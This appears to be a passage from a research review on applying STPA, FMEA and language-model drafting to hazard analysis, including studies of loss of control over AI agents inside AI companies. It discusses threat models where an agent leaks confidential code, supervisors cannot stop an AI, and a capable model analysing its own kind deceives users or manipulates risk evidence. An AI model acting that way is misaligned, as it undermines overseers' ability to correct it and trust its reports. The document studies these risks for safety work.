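To show what a systematic method could add, Mylius used STPA to analyse an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks using other software. The agent helps researchers inside an AI company and works with confidential code. The scenario is hypothetical and comes from a published sketch of a safety case.

Mylius listed six losses and concentrated on one, the unauthorised loss of the company's intellectual property. The 18 hazards came from a threat model that the analysis assumed someone had already made, so the demonstration did not test how well STPA finds hazards in step 1. Mylius then followed four unsafe control actions back to their causes:

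- **Organisational:** staff responsible for security lacked the authority to stop work that research managers wanted to finish.
- **Human:** the designers had assumed that a person checking the agent's work would always judge it soundly.
- **Technical:** a function contained a software bug, and no feedback would have revealed that it had not worked.

The best argument for analysing the whole organisation is that a company could test the AI model thoroughly without learning that its security staff lack authority. But the demonstration is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. Mylius compared the results with the safety case sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and no other team held an ordinary workshop on the same scenario.

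Mylius reports no use of a language model, so the demonstration doesn't measure how well one performs the analysis.

### Two studies of loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) prepared a table of possible causes. They took a simple control loop, in which a person supervises a system containing AI, and asked how the AI could make each part of the loop inadequate. For example, the system may process information much faster than its supervisor, or a company may depend on it too much to want to switch it off. Safety engineers can use these entries as prompts in step 4, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

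The table covers only systems already in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and AI that improves itself, and Barrett and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. They also discuss a more basic objection, that if people cannot control a very advanced AI, a diagram of how they control it describes something that doesn't exist. They reply that drawing the diagram may help designers realise this and decide not to build the system. But the analysts would have to recognise the problem themselves, because the diagram has the same arrow from the supervisor to the AI whether or not the AI would obey.

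*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and Kryś, June 2026) applies three methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents.

One of the three, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, is a relative of STPA that looks for gaps in an early description of who is responsible for what. It found about 50 places where the public description was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents require an assessment of catastrophic risk but don't identify who carries it out. They also identify someone who can expand the use of an AI system, but nobody who can restrict it. The companies may have such people without naming them publicly.

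With STPA, the researchers identified possible delays. Someone may recognise that an AI system needs to stop, but the company's approval process takes so long that the command comes too late. With FRAM, they looked for ways that everyday work could weaken oversight without anything failing, such as small exceptions that build up over months. They had no operational data from a company, so they present all of these as possibilities to investigate.

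The researchers used a language model in all three methods. One copy drafted loss scenarios, a second sorted them, and a model suggested patterns for the FRAM analysis. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider. They did not have anyone write scenarios without a model, so we can't tell whether that happened here.

### A trail guide and a calendar assistant

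Hazard analysis can also help with ordinary products that contain AI. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) proposed using STPA on a program that answers questions about military planning orders, which can exceed 100 pages each. Developers already had plenty of general advice on AI safety, but they couldn't tell from it which parts mattered for their own program.

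Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails, with GPT-4o helping throughout. As they describe in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, they went through the following steps:

1. The model suggested people with a stake in the app, including indirect ones such as local businesses. The list had 20 entries.
2. It turned what each of them values into losses, 145 in total.
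3. It proposed 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses, in a few minutes and for less than $2.
4. It merged similar hazards while the researchers supervised how broad each one should be, which left 50.
5. It suggested 10 to 15 ways to control each hazard. The researchers chose three hazards, adapted some of the suggestions and drew a control structure.
6. They examined one control action, in which data scientists change the app's language model or its instructions, and used the results to revise their design.

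The model was good at identifying a wide range of hazards. It proposed, for example, that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. The last step also showed that the researchers' own plan included a dashboard for monitoring the app but made no one responsible for checking that the operator kept looking at it.

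However, many of the 50 hazards would not count as hazards in ordinary STPA. One is that the app has no central dashboard, which is a missing feature. Leveson and Thomas expect an analysis to need at most about ten hazards. The researchers pursued only poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They listed the recommendation of dangerous trails, which could get a hiker killed, but did not analyse it further. They aimed to illustrate the method, but a real team with 50 hazards of such different importance would also have to choose which to pursue, and could easily choose badly.

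Hong and colleagues warn against relying on models to automate the whole analysis. They want developers to judge how serious each hazard is, decide what to focus on and think beyond the model's suggestions. They also worry that developers without safety training may do a more superficial analysis when a model makes it easy.

Two of the same researchers and four others studied a calendar assistant in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The assistant can read events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, disclosing the appointment. Every tool has worked as designed, so this is the kind of accident STPA is meant to find.

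The team listed what users and other attendees value, turned these values into losses, and derived two requirements from them: emails must not reveal private information without the user's permission, and the assistant must promptly tell all other attendees about any change. They then wrote the requirements as formal rules and had a program search for sequences of actions that would break them. The program found violations when the rules were not enforced and none when they were, at least among sequences of limited length. These are early results from one small example. The program can prove only that the assistant meets the requirements people gave it. The team also omitted the control structure and the table of unsafe control actions, which might have revealed further requirements.

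| Analysis | System | Analysts | Help from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylius | Research agent inside an AI company | One researcher | None reported |
| Hong and colleagues | Trail app | Three university researchers | Throughout |
| Barrett and colleagues | Any AI system that a person supervises | Five researchers | None credited |
| Doshi and colleagues | Calendar assistant | Six university researchers | None reported |
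| Carlucci and colleagues | Coding agent inside an AI company | Four researchers | Drafted and grouped loss scenarios, suggested FRAM patterns |

### Why AI systems are harder to analyse

Few people know both AI and STPA. Mylius expects that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA for a pilot study in a few weeks, but most people who know an AI company's systems well probably lack that background. The group doing this research is also small. Fillingham co-wrote both studies of loss of control, and both teams thank Mylius for advice or comments. The two teams' agreement that STPA suits AI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

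The accident record is also short. Carlucci and colleagues note that no catastrophic loss of control has happened, so its probability can't be estimated from a past rate. STPA doesn't need probabilities, but engineers in other industries can check an analysis against real accidents, and analysts of AI systems have few to check against. A model that drafts a HAZOP for a refinery can draw on decades of published accident reports, while much of its training text about AI agents is speculation. Without a reference analysis of an AI company, nobody can calculate the recall of a model's draft.

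AI systems and the rules for them change quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. When a company replaces one model with another, safeguards designed around the old model may become inadequate. The analysis can also become outdated without looking any different. For example, analysts might mark a cell as not applicable because the agent can't complete long tasks without help. If the next release can, their reason no longer holds, but the cell still looks complete. Mylius argues that the links between STPA's entries make it easier to find what needs revising, but this works only if the analysts recorded their assumptions.

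Comparing the analyses of two releases is also difficult. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same documents, and a language model's answers vary between runs. If the new analysis contains 20 more unsafe control actions than the old one, the system may have become more dangerous, or someone may just have drawn its control structure in more detail.

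### When a model analyses its own kind

Unlike a language model that analyses a train, one that analyses an AI system may be part of that system or closely related to it, because the most convenient model for an AI company to use is its own newest one. This overlap has already occurred in harmless cases. GPT-4o helped to analyse the trail app, which runs inside ChatGPT, and Tetteh and colleagues used their tool to analyse itself.

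When a language model analyses a system built on the same model, a single weakness can both create a hazard and cause the analysis to miss it. For example, a model that tends to treat official-looking web pages as reliable may act on false information when used as an agent. When used as an analyst, it may fail to list this as a cause of accidents for the same reason. A model from another company might identify the problem, but it has probably been trained on much of the same text. No one seems to have tested whether models miss more hazards in systems built on themselves than in other systems.

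A more capable model might also deliberately mislead its users. Anthropic considers this in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that assessments of threats from AI then meet very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence.

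The evidence can become less independent without any deception. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work. Similarly, if a model drafts the hazard analysis table for one release and the company uses it as the template for the next, an early omission may survive for years.

### The case for using models anyway

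A language model's draft of a hazard analysis should be compared with what would exist without it. In aviation, the alternative is an analysis by trained experts. At an AI company it may be a list from a workshop, and for a small app it is often nothing. Hong and colleagues' list of hazards cost less than $2, and even if most of the entries were useless, they used it to consider dangers they would otherwise have missed.

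Speed matters more when analysing AI than most other systems, because a company that releases a model every few months can't spend five months on each new analysis. A language model could go through the table from the previous analysis overnight and pick out every entry that depends on the previous release being unable to do something. An engineer can then check those entries against test results. Many of the language model's other suggestions are easy to check too. For example, if it suggests that the security team may lack the authority to stop an agent, someone can ask the team.

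The danger is that a company will treat the draft as proof that it has assessed the risks. Laws now require companies to explain how they assess risk, and a completed table would look like a good explanation even if nobody had thought about it. This matters little for the trail app, whose developers would probably not have done a hazard analysis anyway, but a great deal when a company is deciding whether to release its most capable model. That model can suggest hazards for people to investigate, but the company should not rule out a hazard just because the model has marked it as not applicable.

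## What experts still do and how their workload changes

A language model can fill every cell of an STPA table or every row of an FMEA form, but people still have to decide what the analysis covers and whether its entries are true. These jobs need different kinds of expert:

| Job | Who has to do it | What they have to know or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Someone with authority over the project, advised by domain experts | Which outcomes count as losses, and where the system ends |
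| Confirming the control structure | Operators, maintenance staff and designers | Who can really give each command, and what feedback they get |
| Judging causes | Domain experts | Whether the chain of events could happen in this system |
| Finding omissions | Domain experts and a method expert | What people do that no document records, and where the method should have produced an entry |
| Rating risk | Domain experts who have seen the system in use | How badly people would be hurt, and whether they could get out of the way |
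| Choosing measures | Designers and operators | What would work, what it would cost, and what new hazards it would create |
| Signing off | A lead method expert and an accountable manager | Whether the analysis is good enough to act on |

Siddique divides the competence needed for hazard analysis into knowledge of the system, knowledge of the standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the particular setting, and judgement gained by comparing past predictions with what happened. Language models do best on standards and paperwork, and find the setting harder. If a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the risk is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. A model can probably distinguish these cases if it is told where the robot will work, but someone first has to find out that the company plans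 to sell the robot to families.

Good evidence supports leaving risk ratings to people, since the SAFARI models wrote plausible hazards but rated them badly. Nair and colleagues also compared how models and experts ranked the 79 new radiotherapy failures. The concordance index, roughly the share of pairs that models and experts put in the same order, was 0.53. They call this modest agreement, but it is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random ordering.

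A model trained for the task may do better. In *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), a model fine-tuned for preliminary security risk analysis made fewer classification errors than six of seven human experts and finished in 18 seconds. A general-purpose model did worse than the experts. The more experienced experts made less severe mistakes, a difference that error counts don't measure.

Experts disagree with one another about ratings too. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately rated 34 possible failures on ten-point scales. Their scores for 17 of the failures differed by more than five points on at least one scale. When they met to agree on final scores, they also removed two failures and added four. A team that simply accepted a model's scores would have had less reason to meet and might have missed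 those four.

Choosing measures also depends on local knowledge. In *Failure mode and effects analysis* (Schuller, Burns and colleagues, 2017), the highest-rated failure in a small American radiotherapy clinic was that a busy front desk might not book a patient's follow-up appointment. The staff added the appointment to the discharge instructions and began walking patients to the desk when they had time. By their own scoring, the risk priority number fell from 648 to 72. A model could have suggested the same measures, but only the staff could say whether anyone would have time to walk patients to the desk.

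### The arithmetic of reviewing a draft

Whether a draft saves expert time depends on how the time for reviewing and repairing it compares with the time for writing it:

time saved = items × (writing time − review time − error rate × repair time) − time spent searching for omissions

This example uses the 120 cells of the train-door table and assumes that an expert needs 10 minutes to write an entry, 4 minutes to review one and 12 minutes to repair a wrong one, and that the search for omissions takes 5 hours. If 30% of the entries are wrong, repairs average 3.6 minutes per entry, and the experts save 120 × (10 − 4 − 3.6) = 288 minutes, or 4.8 hours, on the entries. After the search, they lose 0.2 hours overall. If 10% are wrong, they save 4.6 hours overall. They break even at an error rate of about 29%.

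Even a perfect draft would save only 7 of the 20 hours that writing takes, because the experts wouldn't know it was perfect. They would still spend 8 hours reviewing it and 5 hours looking for gaps.

All these values are assumptions, and changing them can reverse the result. Experts who write their own table should also search it for omissions. If that search would also take 5 hours, the draft adds no search time, and the saving at a 10% error rate rises from 4.6 to 9.6 hours. But models often produce more entries than people would. If the draft contains 240 entries where the experts would have written 120, the extra ones take at least 8 hours to review, which more than cancels the 4.6-hour saving.

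Skipping the search is the easiest way to save time. At a 30% error rate, it turns a small loss of time into a saving of 4.8 hours, and the finished table looks the same with or without the search.

The formula also adds everyone's hours together, so it doesn't show who does the work. In the 2024 satellite test, ChatGPT took up about two hours of a method expert's time, while a newcomer would have taken up 10 to 20 minutes of it. Mylius expects the burden on domain experts to fall, but the burden on method experts could rise at the same time.

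### What people have timed

Staff at Schuller's clinic, which kept unusually good records of the work, spent about 258 person-hours on an FMEA of stereotactic radiosurgery without using AI. This procedure treats small targets with precisely aimed radiation. The staff listed 409 failure modes. The hours exclude a five-day course for the facilitator.

| Task | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Introducing the department to the method | 48 |
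| Recruiting the team | 8 |
| Training the team | 16 |
| Mapping the treatment process | 66 |
| Listing and rating failures | 120 |

Listing and rating each failure took about 18 person-minutes. If a model halved that time, the whole project would take 23% less time. If it eliminated the task, 138 hours of work would remain, though a model might also shorten the mapping.

The team first tried to divide the list among individuals and small groups. Schuller and colleagues report that this failed because people lacked time and confidence, and the work progressed only when the facilitator held weekly sessions. An LLM draft might have made people more confident, though perhaps more than its quality justified.

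In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff at a children's and adolescents' hospital service proposed 19 topics for analysis over six months and completed eight. They dropped seven of the others because participants had no time. For teams this short of time, a faster method could mean more analyses instead of shorter ones, a hope also expressed in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*.

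Siddique reports that some vendors and consulting firms claim AI reduces certification effort by 60 to 80%. Idaho National Laboratory provides a more detailed estimate. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft tool based on GPT-4o draft one chapter of a safety document for a hypothetical small reactor. Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the draft estimated that the tool would halve the time needed to write the document. Nobody measured the time saved, although the laboratory later calls the reduction "demonstrated".

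The reviewers had plenty to correct. The draft mentioned boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor. It gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the test facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. It contained few of the numbers that a safety analyst would expect, and it included leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the AI agents. Some of these problems arose because the software was a pre-release version that couldn't read tables or images, and because design data were missing. The chapter was a general description of the plant and its safety case, so the estimate is weak evidence about hazard analysis itself.

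Two experiments that did measure speed found smaller effects. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 students to look for badly written requirements with and without ChatGPT. The students took about as long either way.

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) studied people working out what a program does without its source code. With a language model, experts recognised standard algorithms up to two or three times faster, but their overall rate of understanding did not rise significantly. They often spent the time saved on the unfamiliar parts of the program. If hazard analysts did the same, their workload would not shrink, but they would spend more of their time on the unusual parts of a system, where a model is least likely to help.

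### How a reviewer comes to accept a wrong result

After the satellite test, Thomas applied STPA to the facilitator, the person supervising ChatGPT. The facilitator is the controller, whose control actions are to instruct ChatGPT, correct it and accept its work. The feedback consists of ChatGPT's proposed results, its reviews of them, and its assurances that they are correct.

Thomas lists three unsafe control actions: the facilitator gives inadequate instructions, fails to correct results that are wrong or incomplete, or accepts them. The causes are ordinary ones:

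- **Decision-making:** A large volume of results arrives very quickly, so the facilitator relies on quick rules, such as looking for the mistakes that human learners usually make.
- **False beliefs:** ChatGPT can recite the handbook's list of common mistakes, so the facilitator believes that it understands them and has avoided them.
- **Misleading feedback:** ChatGPT fixes the exact words that the facilitator objected to, which looks like learning, but leaves related mistakes in place.

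These causes reinforce one another. Suppose a facilitator tells ChatGPT that "thermal control system malfunction" is a component failure, not a hazard. ChatGPT corrects that line, explains the rule accurately and says it has checked the rest. A person who did this would probably have understood the rule, so the facilitator reasonably skims the other forty lines and accepts them.

Thomas does not estimate how often this happens or say how to prevent it, but the analysis suggests some remedies. A team could limit how many entries a reviewer receives at once, remove the model's assurances from the draft, and have the reviewer check a random sample of entries in depth before accepting any. Thomas also warns that a human and a model could just as well combine their weaknesses as their strengths, though people usually expect the latter.

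### The competence shadow

A reviewer may also think of fewer hazards after reading a draft. Siddique's paper, published in March 2026, calls this the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms, each with an assumed strength:

- The reviewer thinks in the draft's categories, which leaves 80% of the possible hazards within reach.
- Checking what the draft contains takes 70% of the effort, so only 30% goes into looking for more.
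- A reviewer who thinks of a hazard that the draft lacks may doubt it, and keeps only 70% of such ideas.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule to 60% of its former length.

Siddique multiplies these four factors to get 0.10 (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). An expert who would find 85% of the safety issues without a draft therefore finds only about 9% of those the draft missed. If the draft contains 65% of all issues, the reviewed version contains 68% (65% plus 9% of the remaining 35%), much less than the 85% the expert would have found without the draft.

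The paper compares this with three other ways of working. In the formulas below, *h* is the share of issues that a person working alone finds (0.85), *a* is the share that the AI finds (0.65) and *c* is the combined shadow (0.10).

| Arrangement | Who does what | Share of issues found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI drafts and a person reviews | *a* + (1 − *a*)*ch* | 68% |
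| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, then someone combines the results | 1 − *ρs* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)³(1 − *a*) | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People do the analysis and the AI does formatting and cross-references | *h*(1 − *εδ*) | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person finishes an analysis, then asks the AI for gaps | *h* + (1 − *h*)*t*(1 − *r*)*a* | 90% |

As before, *ρ* (0.3) and *s* (0.4) describe blind spots that all the analysts share. For tool augmentation, *ε* is the chance that some safety reasoning slips into the AI's clerical work (0.03), and *δ* is the share of issues this affects (0.5). In the last row, *t* is the share of the AI's good suggestions that the person accepts (0.7), and *r* is how much the person's analysis narrows the AI's search (0.3).

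Siddique proves that these results follow from the definitions. If the four effects exist, multiply together and have these strengths, a reviewed draft will be worse than an expert's own analysis. But Siddique describes the strengths as illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The closest evidence in the paper is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task beyond its abilities. The experiment supports the general worry but doesn't measure the strength of any of the four effects.

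The comparison between arrangements is also not quite fair, because the 88% for independent analysis requires three analysts, while the 68% for serial dependency has one reviewer. Serial dependency would reach 73% with three reviewers, and independent analysis would reach 84% with one analyst. The gap is still large when the number of people is the same, but the same formula gives 87.8% for three people without AI, so the AI adds only about 0.15 percentage points to their work.

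Time pressure also affects the comparison. Siddique cuts the reviewer's time by 40% but makes no such cut in the 90% example, even though that arrangement's definition allows for time pressure while the person works alone. The same cut would reduce the person's own share from 85% to 51% and the total to about 67%, slightly worse than reviewing a draft. On these assumptions, asking people to work first helps only if they get enough time.

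The paper states that the AI would have to find at least 74% of issues for a reviewed draft to match the expert alone, but this number seems to be wrong. Putting the example's values into the paper's formula gives about 84%.

### Two imperfect searches

Radpour (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. The paper responds to a laboratory safety test whose developers judged AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that people also work in laboratories, that they get tired and overlook things, and that a hazard goes unnoticed only if both the person and the AI miss it.

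If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI independently misses 30%, together they miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the person is tired and misses half, together they miss 15%. The AI reduces the share of missed hazards by 14 percentage points in the first case and 35 in the second, so a mediocre assistant is most useful when the person is performing poorly.

These figures depend on the word "independently". If *p* and *q* are the two shares missed and *r* is the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is

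*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If the correlation between the person's misses and the AI's is 0.5, the share of hazards that both miss is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%. Adding the AI then reduces the missed hazards from 20% to 15%, rather than to the 6% expected if the misses were independent. At the highest correlation possible with these values, about 0.76, the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, so it doesn't help.

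A correlation of 0.5 is only an example, but some correlation is likely because some hazards, such as a technician's undocumented shortcut, are hard for both a model and an office-based engineer to find. Radpour recognises the problem and considers it most dangerous when errors coincide because people defer to the AI. The argument depends on the AI being an additional check and on people continuing to look for hazards themselves.

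An expert who lists hazards before seeing the model's list can't copy its omissions, so if both miss the same hazards, it's because they draw on the same knowledge. A reviewer who starts with the model's draft may also fail to look for hazards beyond those it lists.

The two papers imply different values for the share of a draft's omissions that its reviewer finds. Suppose that the draft omits 30% of hazards and the reviewer keeps everything in it that is correct. Under Radpour's assumption of independence, the reviewer finds 80% of the omitted hazards, so the final analysis misses 6% of all hazards. Under Siddique's assumptions, the reviewer finds about 9% of the omitted hazards, and the analysis misses 27% of all hazards. The same person working alone would miss 20%, so reviewing the draft is better only if the reviewer finds more than a third of its omissions. A test with deleted hazards,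 like the one suggested earlier for qualifying a tool, would measure this share, but nobody seems to have published such a result.

Working separately takes longer, because the expert has to write a full analysis and then compare it with the model's. But a team doesn't have to do this at every step, and Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity. In STPA, the obvious parts to do independently are the losses, hazards and control structure, because they are short and an omission there affects the most later work. A model could then draft the long table in step 3, which would save the expert the most writing.

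### How good analyses are without a model

Analyses made without a language model can be poor too. In the government-funded STPA that Thomas and Young audited, 57 of 70 items scored zero. They blame the lack of a facilitator, training and a plan for reviews. The project isn't typical, because the auditors were brought in when it was failing. They also describe a US Air Force team that had training and a facilitator and applied STPA in one or two weeks, before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

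Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested beginners more systematically. Three groups of seven students analysed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different technique for each system, after two hours of training in that technique.

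| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row recall, but its three figures add up to 100%. Unless no two techniques found the same requirement, the total they divided by seems to count each requirement once for every technique that found it. If all three techniques had found the same 20 requirements, each would have scored 33%. The second row is a better measure of omissions. Even with STPA, the students missed about 30% of the types of requirement that some group had found.

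STPA took the longest but produced the most requirements per hour. The students had two hours for each task, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. The experiment supports STPA as a method for beginners, but three group results per technique are too few to show how much better it is.

Experienced professionals also overlook possible failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the failures listed by two English hospital teams with 22 reported incidents involving the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses.

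A missed dose is an obvious danger. STPA's table has a cell for "dose not given", and HAZOP has the guide word "no", so either method would have made the teams consider it. A language model would very probably have listed it too. Shebl and colleagues relied on incidents that staff chose to report, and 22 is a small number. But the result supports using a model or a grid to catch ordinary omissions, even those made by people who know the work well.

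### Whether novices gain

The evidence on beginners is mixed. In EURECOM's study, novices who used a language model understood programs 98% faster and approached the speed of experts. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested 58 people on two security tasks. With a model's help, the 34 who looked for fraudulent emails raised fewer false alarms, and the 24 who looked for network intrusions missed fewer.

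Students in Broccia's study looked for signs of poor quality in the requirements for two simple video games, such as vague pronouns or contradictory requirements. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were about 8% higher without ChatGPT, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. ChatGPT made no difference to how well they judged which of the problems they had found were harmful.

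Feedback may be one reason for the difference. Someone studying a program can often run it to see whether an explanation was right, but someone checking a list of requirements gets no sign that they have missed a contradiction. Hazard analysis is more like checking requirements, because a beginner who accepts a false cause or overlooks a missing controller may not find out for years. A model may therefore help novices most with things they can check, such as the meaning of a term or the format of an entry.

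### Where future experts would come from

Reviewing a draft well takes skills that people have so far learned by writing analyses themselves. In Broccia's experiment, students inspected one specification with ChatGPT and another without it. Those who began without it improved by about 12% between sessions, and those who began with it by about 7%. Broccia and colleagues conclude that early help may slow learning. Both figures are estimates from a statistical model, which had to separate the effect of practice from the effect of gaining or losing ChatGPT in the second session. A third session in which nobody used ChatGPT would have measured learning more directly. The students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A better model might slow learning more, since students would have less reason to question it.

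The time method experts spend correcting a newcomer helps train someone who can later work alone and eventually teach others, whereas ChatGPT soon stopped applying corrections in the satellite test. An organisation that gives its routine entries to a model may save time on this year's analyses but have fewer people able to review analyses in ten years.

Broccia and colleagues recommend that students learn to inspect by hand before using a model. This fits well with Thomas and Young's advice for STPA, which is to teach for two to five days and then have trainees work on a real project with a facilitator who assigns and reviews their work. After that, trainees could compare their own tables with a model's and practise on drafts in which the facilitator has planted errors and deleted hazards. This would give them feedback that real projects seldom provide and show the facilitator which trainees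 were ready to review a draft alone.
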